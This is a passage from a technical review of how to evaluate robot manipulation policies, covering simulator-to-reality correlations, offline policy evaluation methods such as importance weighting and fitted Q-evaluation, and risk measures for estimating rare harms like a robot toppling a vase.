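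In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka and colleagues did not adapt the policies to their simulator. Over seven tasks and five policies, the mean r for task success was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. When they ran the same policies in PolaRiS scenes, also without extra training, the mean r was more than 0.59 lower. Since they were testing a rival system and left out this important training step, the result mainly confirms that PolaRiS needs it. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates for its own system of digital copies, and proposes using the system to screen policies before selective tests on the robot.

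The detailed SimFoundry results show how little these scores depend on calibration. Here are four of the seven tasks, with the policies in the same order in both columns of rates:

| Task | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88 | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80 | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Clear table | 0, 40, 0, 8, 16 | 12, 36, 0, 28, 28 | 0.810 | 0.016 |
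| Stack dishware | 100, 100, 40 | 34, 64, 0 | 0.883 | 0 |
| Store marker | 48, 60, 32 | 4, 20, 0 | 0.915 | 0 |

For the marker and the cup, the simulator predicts the real success rates almost exactly. For storing the marker in a drawer, its correlation with the real results is above 0.9 and its MMRV is perfect, but it predicts a 4% success rate for a policy that succeeds in 48% of real attempts. Across the study, the average gap between real and simulated success is about 9 percentage points on the four easier tasks, which the policies attempted without task-specific training. It is about 36 points on the three harder tasks, for which Ranawaka and colleagues trained the policies on real demonstrations. Yet the average correlation is nearly the same in both groups, at 0.92 and 0.90.

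The number of policies also matters, and the three harder tasks had only three each. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give an r above 0.9 about one time in seven. With five policies, it would happen about one time in fifty.

### The error depends on the policy

If a simulator were wrong by the same factor for every policy, a few real trials would reveal the factor and the problem would be solved. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, provide the clearest evidence that it doesn't work like this. They built stations where a robot runs trials, scores them and resets the scene by itself, and they compared the results with trials run by people and with SIMPLER. Each method used 50 trials per policy and task. The table gives the success rates in the trials run by people, followed by the simulated rates, in per cent:

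| Task | OpenVLA | Open π0 | MiniVLA | SuSIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 80 / 64 | 48 / 68 | 64 / 60 | 4 / 0 |
| Close the drawer | 92 / 4 | 90 / 48 | 98 / 46 | 26 / 82 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 2 / 2 | 14 / 90 | 76 / 20 | 0 / 14 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 0 / 0 | 94 / 12 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

Two further policies failed every real trial on these tasks and almost every simulated one.

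Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, put the eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 real trials but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. The error reversed when the task was to put the eggplant in the basket, which the policy did in 7 of 50 real trials and 45 of 50 simulated ones. The policy, eggplant and scene were the same in both tasks, so even a correction fitted to this policy on one task would fail on the other. When the task was to close the drawer, OpenVLA did far worse in simulation than in reality, and SuSIE did far better.

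The sink task is also a real version of the vase example. Across all six policies, r is 0.85 and MMRV is 0, because Open π0 came first both in simulation and on the real robot, where every other policy scored zero. On the basket task, r is 0.13 and MMRV is 0.22. A developer who picked the policy with the highest simulated score on that task would have chosen Open π0, at 90%, over MiniVLA, which succeeded more than five times as often on the real robot.

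Zhou and colleagues added the drawer scene and the sink task to SIMPLER themselves, so some of the errors may come from their version rather than from the method. But anyone who builds a simulation of their own robot station could introduce similar errors.

The likely explanation is that policies react differently to the details a simulator gets wrong, such as the shade of the arm. In Li and colleagues' can-grasping task, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X, which was trained on the same dataset, was much less affected. To test whether this difference occurred only in simulation, Li and colleagues covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

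PolaRiS shows a similar pattern. One of the five policies lost much more in the simulator than the others. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because its underlying model had not been trained on robot data before, but they have not tested that explanation.

A correlation between simulated and real performance measured on five policies is evidence about those five and, more weakly, about similar policies. A new policy with a different architecture or training set may be sensitive to a simulator error that did not affect any of the five. Choosing policies by their simulated score makes this problem worse, since the top scorer among many candidates is likely to rank first partly because simulator errors raised its score.

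### Does any of this carry over to harm?

The correlations reported for SIMPLER, PolaRiS, SimFoundry and AutoEval all concern task success or progress. None compares real and simulated rates of unsafe behaviour.

The tasks also leave out much of what a safety tester would worry about. They include picking up a can, stacking dishes and closing a drawer, mostly with rigid objects and with nobody in the robot's way. Zhou and colleagues had a real cloth-folding task but left it out of the simulator comparison because SIMPLER's simulator could not handle cloth at the time. They consider liquids similarly hard to simulate. Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complex contacts are still a challenge for current simulators. Good agreement on rigid objects therefore gives little reason to trust a simulated spill rate, and even less to trust a simulated force on somebody's hand.

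Even for a rigid vase, harm can depend on physical details that hardly affect whether the robot completes its task. Suppose a robot is putting a mug on a shelf, and its gripper slowly pushes a vase sideways at height h above the table. Let b be the distance from the vase's centre to the edge of its base, and μ the friction coefficient between base and table. The vase slides if μ is below b/h and tips if μ is above it. With b = 4 cm and h = 12 cm, the boundary is 0.33. The mug reaches the shelf both in simulation and in reality, but a real vase with μ = 0.36 falls over, while a simulated one with μ = 0.30 (only a sixth too low) slides a little and stays upright.

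Errors of that size are easy to make when friction comes from a table of typical values. Jain and colleagues tested how much they matter by randomly changing friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%. All the policies scored lower, but the correlation with real progress stayed at 0.76 or above. They conclude that the ranking is robust to such errors, which is reasonable for progress scores. But in the vase example, the same errors can determine whether an accident happens at all. Jain and colleagues also found that most of the mismatch in task performance came from differences in the images rather than in the physics. That may not hold for harm, which often depends on a brief contact.

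A simulated policy also has to reach a hazard before it can cause an accident there. In the SimFoundry drawer task, π0 stored the marker in 4% of simulated attempts and 48% of real ones. A tester watching the simulation would rarely see what the arm does at the end of the task, so a low simulated unsafe rate might only mean that the policy kept failing early. When Ranawaka and colleagues started some simulated episodes halfway through, for example with the drawer already open, the mean correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.90 to 0.95. A safety tester could likewise start an episode with the gripper next to a vase. This would show what the policy does there but not how often it would get there by itself, and the tester needs both to estimate an unsafe rate.

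Developers can use real trials to correct a simulator's bias, provided the trials record the harm. AutoEval's trials would not be enough. In one run of 50 episodes on the sink task, harsh contact with the scene caused motor failures in many episodes. The system automatically repeated those trials and reported only the ones without a motor failure. This gives a cleaner success rate but removes some of the episodes that matter most for a safety test.

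## What can recorded robot data say about a policy that has never run?

Robot labs accumulate recordings as they work, mostly of operators' demonstrations and attempts by older policies. A developer can feed these recordings to a new policy and see which actions it outputs, without building a copy of the scene or moving the arm. But the recordings only show what happened after the actions of the operators or older policies. The simplest methods don't account for this and only compare the new policy's actions with the recorded ones. Others estimate the new policy's success rate, and the best can now come within a few per cent on tasks that the recordings cover well. The robot studies behind those figures measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it caused harm.

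### Comparing actions with the recording

The easiest check is to measure a policy's open-loop error on held-out demonstrations, but in Cowling's study a motionless policy ranked first on this measure. Cowling convincingly attributes the result to the idle frames at the start of his recordings, before the operator moves, where holding still is the correct answer. After he removed those frames and retrained, the success rate rose from 5% to 49%, but the error on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse. The two errors were measured on different sets of frames, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they gave no sign of the improvement.

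The error also did not help in choosing between similar policies. Within each policy type, policies trained on more demonstrations had lower error and succeeded more often, but the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Cowling found no relation between error and success among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang et al.) attributes much of the problem to averaging. A gripper can move a bottle along many paths, most of them fine, but the grasp is brief and tolerates little error. Mean squared error (MSE) over the whole episode therefore mostly measures harmless differences in the long middle part.

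The method uses a vision-language model to mark the critical intervals in each held-out demonstration, which are those with purposeful contact with an object, precise movement near a target, or visibly difficult or risky manipulation. Within those intervals, a program averages the policy's overlapping action chunks, as the robot's controller would. It then aligns the predicted and recorded actions, allowing small shifts in time so that a grasp one step early doesn't count as a mistake. The score is the median error over the critical steps.

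Restricting the error to critical intervals accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in rank correlation with simulated success. The benefit was clearest among five policies trained on between 20% and 100% of the data. Among these, policies with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often (rank correlation +0.90), and the one with the lowest error had a success rate 9 percentage points below the best. The new score had a rank correlation of −0.70 with success, and choosing by it gave the best policy.

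Huang and colleagues also tested the score on a real Franka arm, with policies trained on different amounts of data. For pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, the new score improved the correlation between error and performance from −0.47 to −0.99. For pulling out a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, the correlation was +0.48 even with the new score, so policies with higher error again tended to perform better. Different operators had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, so the error partly measured differences in their style.

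At best, a score of this kind can rank policies. It is a squared distance between actions, and nobody can convert it into a success rate or a rate of knocked-over vases. It also doesn't account for the direction of an error. A gripper path two centimetres to the left of the recorded one has the same error as a path two centimetres to the right, even if the vase is on the left.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

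Off-policy evaluation aims at the rate itself. The oldest approach, importance weighting, treats the recorded episodes as a biased sample and corrects the bias. Let β be the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and π the target policy. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of what the scene does next. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. If one divides the episode's probability under π by its probability under β, everything else cancels:

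w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the recorded action. The estimated cost of the target policy is the average of w times the recorded cost, and the same formula works for the return.

Suppose an operator moves the mug close past the vase in 20 of 100 episodes, toppling it twice, and goes around it in the other 80 without an accident. The target policy would pass close in 60% of episodes and go around in the other 40%. Each close episode therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated rate of toppling under the target policy is (2 × 3)/100, or 6%. This is correct because the policy passes close in 60% of episodes and a tenth of those passes topple the vase.

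This example has a single decision. The weight of a 200-step episode is the product of 200 ratios. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and that one episode would outweigh everything else in the log. If each is 0.9, the weight is less than a billionth.

Real ratios fluctuate from step to step, so part of this cancels. How much depends on the average squared ratio, which also multiplies over the episode if the steps are independent. With ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 equally likely, the average square is 1.01, which multiplies to about 7 over 200 steps. A thousand recorded episodes are then about as informative as 140 from the target policy itself, which is tolerable. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the average square is 1.25 and the product is about 2 × 10¹⁹, too large for any lab to average out by recording more episodes.

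*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of episodes required can grow as 2 to the power of the episode's length. The same holds for a popular variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) adds that under some further assumptions, the variance must grow exponentially. Another variant weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variance for episodes of limited length.

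With robot data, the method usually fails before length becomes an issue. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE* that robot logs rarely contain the probabilities β(a|s), because the data come from a mixture of operators, scripts and earlier policies, and a human operator has no such number to record. The method can also fail when the target policy always outputs the same action for a given image. Such a policy gives every other action a probability of zero, and a continuous command from the log will almost never match its output exactly.

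Two later ideas reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the long product with a single ratio for each recorded step, which is how often the target policy would be in that situation divided by how often the behaviour policy was. Evaluators have to estimate this ratio from the log alone, and according to Deng and colleagues, nobody has validated that estimation on camera images.

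A doubly robust estimator combines weights with a learned guess Q̂ of each action's cost. For a single decision it averages

Q̂(s, π) + w · (c − Q̂(s, a))

The first term is the guess for the target policy's action, and the second uses the recorded cost c to correct it. The correction averages to zero if the guess is right, even with bad weights, and cancels the error in the guess if the weights are right. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Jiang and Li, applies this method to sequences of decisions, and *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines it with the single ratio per step. Both still need weights, which often can't be computed from robot logs.

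### Learning a value for each action

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does without weights. It learns a function Q(x, a), the expected cost from now on if the robot takes action a after observation x and the target policy takes every action after that. For any recorded step with cost c and next observation x′, this function has to satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = E[c + Q(x′, π(x′))]

If the step ends the episode, the second term drops out. The recording supplies x, a, c and x′, and the target policy supplies only π(x′), the action it would take next. A computer can find π(x′) by running the policy on the recorded image. It doesn't matter who chose a, or with what probability.

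FQE solves the equation by repeated regression. It starts with Q = 0 everywhere and computes a target for each recorded step:

y = c + Q_old(x′, π(x′))

It then fits a new Q to predict y from x and a, replaces the old Q with it, and repeats until the values settle. It estimates the policy's cost by averaging Q(x₁, π(x₁)) over the first observations of the recorded episodes.

Suppose the mug task has three steps: lifting the mug, carrying it and withdrawing the gripper. At each step the gripper can stay close to the vase or keep wide of it. Toppling the vase costs 1 and ends the episode. An operator has recorded 100 episodes:

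| Step | Close to the vase | Wide of the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 40 times, 2 topples | 60 times, no topples |
| Carry | 20 times, 2 topples | 78 times, no topples |
| Withdraw | 16 times, 4 topples | 80 times, no topples |

The target policy lifts wide, carries close and withdraws close. The operator never did the last two in the same episode. FQE needs three rounds:

| Round | Q(withdraw, close) | Q(carry, close) | Q(lift, wide) |
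|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | (2 × 1 + 18 × 0.25)/20 = 0.325 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

In the first round, each value reflects only the accidents at that step. In the second, the 18 close carries that went well get a target of 0.25 instead of 0, because the target policy would go on to withdraw close to the vase. The third round includes this risk in the value of the lift. The target policy is estimated to topple the vase in 32.5% of episodes, compared with 8% for the operator. Importance weighting could not have produced this estimate, because every complete three-step episode in the log would have had a weight of zero.

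FQE reaches its estimate by joining carries from some episodes to withdrawals from others. That is valid only if the observation before the withdrawal contains everything that affects the withdrawal's risk. If a close carry tends to push the vase towards the edge of the shelf and the cameras don't show it, the real risk of the withdrawal is higher than 25%. The log must also contain the target policy's actions. If the operator had never withdrawn close to the vase, the table would have an empty cell, but a neural network would still output a number for it.

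### From grasping scores to RoboFQE

As early as 2019, Google researchers used learned values to judge policies for camera-driven robot arms, but only to rank them. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) studied a grasping task in which an arm had to lift any object out of a bin. Each policy chose the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. They called an action feasible if success was still possible after it, and catastrophic otherwise. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible, whereas actions in failed episodes could have been either. A good Q-function should therefore give higher values, on average, to actions from successful episodes than to recorded actions in general, and the policy's score is the difference between the two averages.

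One method scored 15 policies on 4,000 recorded attempts with a real arm. The policies' true success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and the scores ranked them with a correlation of 0.94. A competing score had reached about 0.8 in simulation but only 0.50 on the real data. In this method, "catastrophic" means only that the grasp can no longer succeed, whether or not anything breaks. The method also requires the policy to have its own Q-function, which a VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations lacks.

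RoboFQE, by Deng and colleagues, fits the Q-function separately from the policy, so the policy only has to output an action for each recorded observation. A pretrained vision model, DINOv3, is fine-tuned to turn the camera images into features, and a text encoder encodes the instruction. The network combines both with the action and outputs one value. The reward is 1 if the episode ends with the task complete and 0 otherwise, so the method as tested estimates success, not harm.

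Many robot logs have no label showing whether an attempt succeeded. A vision-language model used as a success detector can supply this label from the last image of each episode and the instruction. After Deng and colleagues trained such a detector further on LIBERO demonstrations, its labels matched the simulator's in 97.4% of cases.

For each of the four LIBERO suites they used 750 recorded episodes: for every one of ten tasks, 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by partly trained policies. They estimated the return of one policy per suite and compared it with 200 simulated rollouts. They gave the same data to three world models, and a vision-language model judged the generated rollouts. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true return:

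| Suite | Step limit | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 24.2 |
| Object | 280 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 50.0 |
| Long | 520 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 58.8 | 69.2 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the jump on the longest suite to errors that build up as a world model generates each new piece of video from the last. RoboFQE avoids this buildup because it generates no video. Much of RoboFQE's accuracy comes from its pretrained vision model. When they replaced that model with a network trained from scratch, the error rose to between 5.8% and 32.1%.

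The LIBERO figures are harder to interpret because the return was discounted, so a success counts for 1% less with every step it takes. On the longest suite, the policy succeeded in 43% of episodes, but its discounted return was only 0.029. Developers who need a success rate cannot infer it from that return. Discounting may also have exaggerated the world models' errors, because a generated rollout that succeeds 50 steps late loses about 40% of its value. When Deng and colleagues ranked four versions of a policy by plain success rate, Cosmos 2.5-AC did slightly better than RoboFQE on the three shorter suites.

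The test on the CALVIN benchmark used no discounting, and the gap remained. A VLA called X-VLA had to complete chains of five tasks in a simulated room that did not appear in the recordings. It completed 4.32 tasks on average. RoboFQE estimated 3.61, and the best world model estimated 1.59. RoboFQE was nearly exact for the first task (95% against a true 96%) but estimated that the policy would finish all five in 54% of chains, when the true figure was 76%. The recordings contain fewer examples of situations late in a chain. A developer who required the policy to finish all five tasks in 70% of chains, and relied on RoboFQE's estimate, would have rejected a policy that met the requirement.

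The last test used a real SO-101, the low-cost arm that Cowling also used, to stack coloured blocks in three combinations. The log contained 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by one policy. Deng and colleagues used this log to evaluate three other policies, with true success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%, measured over 100 episodes per task. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5% of the true rate, which for the best policy would be about six percentage points. The correlation with real success was 0.90. It is encouraging that the estimates were this close even though the success detector had no extra training this time and was right in only 83.3% of cases.

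The evidence that RoboFQE beats world models is weaker on the real arm. Ctrl-World's error was 10.3%, and with only three training runs the uncertainty was ±5.0 points for RoboFQE and ±10.2 for Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World's correlation was much lower, at 0.49, but a correlation across three policies is not very reliable. RoboFQE can also evaluate the many policies that take the arm's joint positions as an input, because FQE reads those positions from the log. A world model that generates only images cannot provide them. On LIBERO policies of this kind, RoboFQE's error ranged from 6.4% to 21.9%.

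### Where the recordings run out

Deng and colleagues tested logs containing only human demonstrations, nearly all of which succeed. The error rose five- to tenfold, to between 19% and 31%. The data contained too few failures for the network to learn what leads to one, so its values were too high. The world models also did worse on this data, with errors above 100% on several suites. Adding 25 mediocre attempts per task prevented this, so a lab that deletes its failed rollouts loses the data it most needs for evaluation.

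In another test they added a policy that acted at random and never succeeded. Its estimated return should have been zero, but no recording contained similar actions, so the network's estimate had no data behind it. On the Spatial suite the estimates were between about 0.18 and 0.25, as high as those for trained policies, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from estimates based on data. Adding the random policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true returns from 0.93 to 0.54.

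RoboFQE also erred in both directions, underestimating success late in the CALVIN chains and overestimating it for the random policy. A developer therefore can't make its estimates safe by subtracting a fixed margin.

Deng and colleagues recommend RoboFQE for policies whose actions stay close to the recorded ones, such as versions from a single training process. Their tests mostly stay within that range. The four policies they ranked on each LIBERO suite came from one training run, and the three they ranked on the real arm all learned from the demonstrations in the log. They have not shown that the method can rank policies on tasks missing from the data.

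In principle, the same regression could estimate harm if the reward for success were replaced by a penalty for toppling the vase. The detector's accuracy would then matter much more. If a vase topples in 2% of recorded episodes and the detector is wrong about one in six episodes, most of its alarms could be false. The log would also need to contain enough toppled vases for the regression to learn from. Whether recorded data can set an upper limit on the risk of rare harm is a separate problem.

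### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Recorded attempts usually stop after a fixed time. Suppose the limit is 250 steps, and the gripper drops the mug at step 200 and has just picked it up again when the recording ends. This attempt counts as a failure, although the policy might have succeeded twenty steps later. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) study the resulting underestimate of the policy's performance, known as truncation bias, in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*. The bias is worst for policies that recover from their mistakes, because they are often still making progress when time runs out.

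RoboFQE treats the end of a recording as the end of the task. This is correct for estimating how often the policy succeeds within the same time limit, but not if the real robot will have more time or if the logs come from labs with different limits.

Wang and colleagues stop adding up rewards and instead ask whether the policy will ever reach the goal, which control engineers call a liveness problem. Their value function is −1 at the goal and 1 if the policy will never get there. In between it follows the rule

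V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next situation, γ is slightly below 1, and l(s) is −1 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. A situation k steps before the goal then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is about −0.81 ten steps before the goal and 0.27 a hundred steps before it, so the value can be converted back into an expected number of steps.

This alone doesn't help with the mug, because an episode without a goal still gets the value 1 throughout. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the values first from the successful episodes only, then use the results as l(s) in a second calculation over all episodes. If successful episodes contain a similar view of the gripper holding the mug, the cut-off episode is given the value of that view, and the rule carries it back to the earlier steps. An episode counts as a failure throughout only if nothing in it resembles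 a successful episode.

Tests of the two-stage method used two simulated tasks and recordings of a person folding a cloth with a remote-controlled Franka arm. Half the episodes in each set had timed out. One score was the share of moments before a success at which a method correctly predicted that the goal was within reach. The two-stage method scored best on all three tasks, and on the cloth task it more than doubled the next best score. It did somewhat worse than the alternatives on a second score, for recognising that a timed-out episode was not about to succeed. Failed attempts often look like successful ones until something slips, and while they do, the method values them too highly. Someone deciding whether to release a policy would prefer a method that errs by setting values too low.

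The method also needs recordings of the target policy, so it cannot be used to evaluate a policy that has never run. It is useful once a developer has run some cautious real-world trials and wants to learn more from the ones that ran out of time.

Time limits also distort estimates of harm. A 250-step recording cannot show a vase falling at step 260, so the estimated unsafe rate for a longer run is too low. Values taken from longer recordings might correct this too, but Wang and colleagues applied their method only to task completion.

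## Can recorded data put a limit on the risk of rare harm?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and importance weighting can estimate a policy's average cost as well as its average return. Some methods also give an upper limit, which holds with a stated probability, on that cost or on the cost of the worst few episodes. Deciding whether to release a policy requires such a limit. But these limits assume that the log covers whatever the policy might do, and most robot logs show people avoiding hazards.

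### Replacing the reward with a cost

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed FQE to check whether a policy learned from old data would respect safety constraints. Each recorded step in their data has one number for the main objective and one for each constraint, and FQE runs a separate regression for the objective and for each constraint.

Their first test used a grid of 64 squares, some of them holes, with a cost of 1 for stepping into a hole. They recorded 5,000 episodes of a policy that sometimes took a random wrong turn, then trained a new policy that was allowed to fall into a hole in at most 10% of episodes. The new policy stayed within that limit when they ran it. The second test used a simulated racing car, with costs for braking and for straying from the centre of the lane. FQE estimated these costs much more accurately than importance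 weighting or doubly robust methods did. Neither test involved rare harm. The 10% limit in the grid test was about three-quarters of the rate at which the recorded policy fell, so the log contained hundreds of falls.

Le and colleagues point out that a developer can define a new cost long after the recording, provided the recorded data are enough to compute it. Robot logs often lack the necessary data. For example, camera images do not show contact forces. Success labels cannot replace safety labels, because Peng and colleagues' trained policies broke safety rules in some successful episodes. Someone would have to review the episodes and mark when harm occurred and how bad it was, and the resulting estimate would cover only the harms they marked. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 survey of safe manipulation, makes the same point about safety claims in general.

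Le and colleagues also prove a limit on FQE's error. Leaving out a term that shrinks with every round of regression, it is

|true cost − estimated cost| ≤ √γ / (1 − γ)^1.5 · √B · (2d + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. B measures how much more often a policy could reach some situation than it appears in the log, d measures the network's inability to represent the true values, and ε is the error from having limited data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 1,000. To estimate the toppling rate to within one percentage point, a developer would need ε to be about 0.00001, even with perfect coverage (B = 1) and a perfect network (d = 0). The number of recorded steps needed grows with 1/ε², so this would take roughly ten billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Le and colleagues add that nobody can estimate d in general. FQE may well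 be far more accurate than this in practice, but the theorem cannot be used to certify that a robot is safe.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes. In 95 of them it does no damage, in four it chips a mug at a cost of 10, and in one it breaks a vase at a cost of 100. The average cost is 1.4. A second policy never touches the vase but chips a mug in 14 of its 100 episodes, so its average cost is also 1.4.

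Two measures from finance describe the bad end of the distribution. The value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed:

VaR = min { v : P(C ≤ v) ≥ 0.95 }

C is the cost of an episode. The value at risk is 0 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so the policy with the lower value at risk is the one that breaks the vase. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, is (4 × 10 + 100)/5 = 28 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

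CVaR is useful only if the log records how bad each accident was. If each label is either safe or unsafe, and the unsafe rate is below 5%, CVaR is just the unsafe rate divided by 0.05. A developer would need graded labels, such as the health points that Balaji and colleagues subtract for damage in simulation.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than the average. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how errors in the estimated distribution of costs affect each measure. Suppose the estimated share of episodes below any given cost is off by at most one percentage point, and the highest possible cost is 100. The average cost is then off by at most 1, but the CVaR, whose true value is 28, can be off by as much as 20. No such limit applies to errors in the value at risk. If the first policy had caused damage in six episodes instead of five, its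 value at risk would have jumped from 0 to 10.

### Estimating the whole distribution

One curve contains all of these measures: F(v), the share of episodes that cost at most v. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate it by importance weighting:

F̂(v) = (1/n) · (sum of the weights w of all recorded episodes that cost at most v)

Suppose the log consists of the first policy's 100 episodes. Compared with that policy, a new target policy is three times as likely to produce the episode with the broken vase and just as likely to produce each of the four with a chipped mug. The vase episode now counts as 3% of the total instead of 1%, so the average cost rises from 1.4 to 3.4 and the CVaR from 28 to (3 × 100 + 2 × 10)/5 = 64.

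To get a guaranteed limit, Chandak and colleagues choose several cost levels and compute a confidence interval for F at each. If there are five levels and each interval has a 1% chance of being wrong, all five are right with at least 95% probability. Because F never falls as v rises, the intervals confine the whole curve between two staircases. The upper limit on CVaR is the highest CVaR of any curve between them. The staircases also give limits on the average and the value at risk, and all these limits hold together with at least 95% probability.

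This guarantee has several conditions:

- The recorded episodes are independent of each other.
- The behaviour policy had a real chance of taking any action that the target policy might take.
- The log contains the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each recorded action.
- There is a known maximum cost.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a grid world. The limits on CVaR needed more data than those on the median, because CVaR depends on the few worst episodes. Resampling the recorded episodes gave much tighter limits, but without the guarantee.

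Long episodes cause the same problem here as for averages. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reduces it with a doubly robust estimate of the curve, which uses weighted data to correct a learned model of the environment. In two simulated tasks with 200 steps, this beat plain weighting throughout. The uncorrected model could do better still when data were very scarce, but it was poor at predicting the high costs that matter for safety.

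The guarantee for the doubly robust estimate is very loose. With T steps, n episodes and a probability δ of being wrong, the error in F is at most

(w_max)^T · √( (72/n) · ln(8√n / δ) )

where w_max is the largest weight of a single step. For 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.26. So even if the target policy were identical to the behaviour policy, which makes w_max equal to 1, the theorem would only place F within 26 percentage points. With w_max = 1.1 and 200 steps, the limit is 190 million times larger. Huang and colleagues say themselves that it is conservative and that finding a tighter one is an open problem.

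*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) avoids weights by extending FQE to learn the distribution of each action's future cost instead of its average. In each round, a program draws a random future cost from the distribution it has learned for the target policy's next action, adds the recorded cost, and fits a new distribution to the sums. Like FQE, the method depends on good coverage and a good fit.

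The method can also learn several quantities jointly, which would be useful for safety. Suppose two separate runs of FQE estimate that a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes and is unsafe in 20%. The share of episodes that are both successful and unsafe could then be anything from 0 to 20%. A joint distribution of success and harm would give that share. Wu and colleagues tested their method only on a simulated puzzle in which the agent has to find the right sequence of actions.

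### What robot logs leave out

If a lab keeps only its clean demonstrations, every cost in its log is zero. FQE fitted to that log estimates zero cost for every policy, including one that swings the arm at random. Importance weighting gives the same result, because any weight times zero is zero. Deng and colleagues found that their estimates of success were similarly far too optimistic when the logs contained only demonstrations.

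Even a log that includes every accident can understate a risk if the operator chose when to take it. Suppose the vase stands on a loose mat in half of all episodes. The operator can see the mat, but the cameras do not record it. Passing close to the vase topples it 20% of the time when the mat is there and never when it is not, so the operator passes close only when there is no mat. The log then shows many close passes and no toppled vases. A policy that always passes close would topple the vase in 10% of episodes, but any estimate from this log would be zero.

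If the behaviour policy is a program that stored its probabilities, Chandak and colleagues' method can correct for information that the target policy lacks, provided the program sometimes passed close with the mat there. For a human operator, a developer can only estimate the probabilities from the log, and Chandak and colleagues write that the limits are then no longer guaranteed. If the operator also saw things that were not logged, the estimate can stay wrong however much data there is. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies the further complication of a behaviour policy whose choices depend on earlier events in the episode, as an operator's often do.

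Even with known probabilities and a recorded accident, a large log may contain little information. Suppose one of 10,000 episodes is unsafe and has a weight of 500. That episode alone adds 500/10,000, or five percentage points, to the estimated unsafe rate. The effective sample size measures how much such uneven weights reduce the value of a log:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If all weights are equal, n_eff is the number of episodes. If the other 9,999 episodes share a total weight of 9,500 equally, n_eff is only 386. If the unsafe episode had by chance not occurred, the remaining weights would all be equal, n_eff would be 9,999, and the estimated unsafe rate would be zero. The log would therefore look most reliable when it had missed the accident, and the only clue would be that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1.

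A stricter measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action in a situation and how often the log contains that action there. The ratio is infinite if the policy takes even one action that the log lacks in that situation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proposes a milder measure, the probability that an episode reaches any poorly covered situation. Under this measure, a policy that strays from the data in 1% of episodes adds only a small amount to the possible error. However, the paper does not claim that an arbitrary finite log is enough to estimate this probability.

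### Limits that allow for missing data

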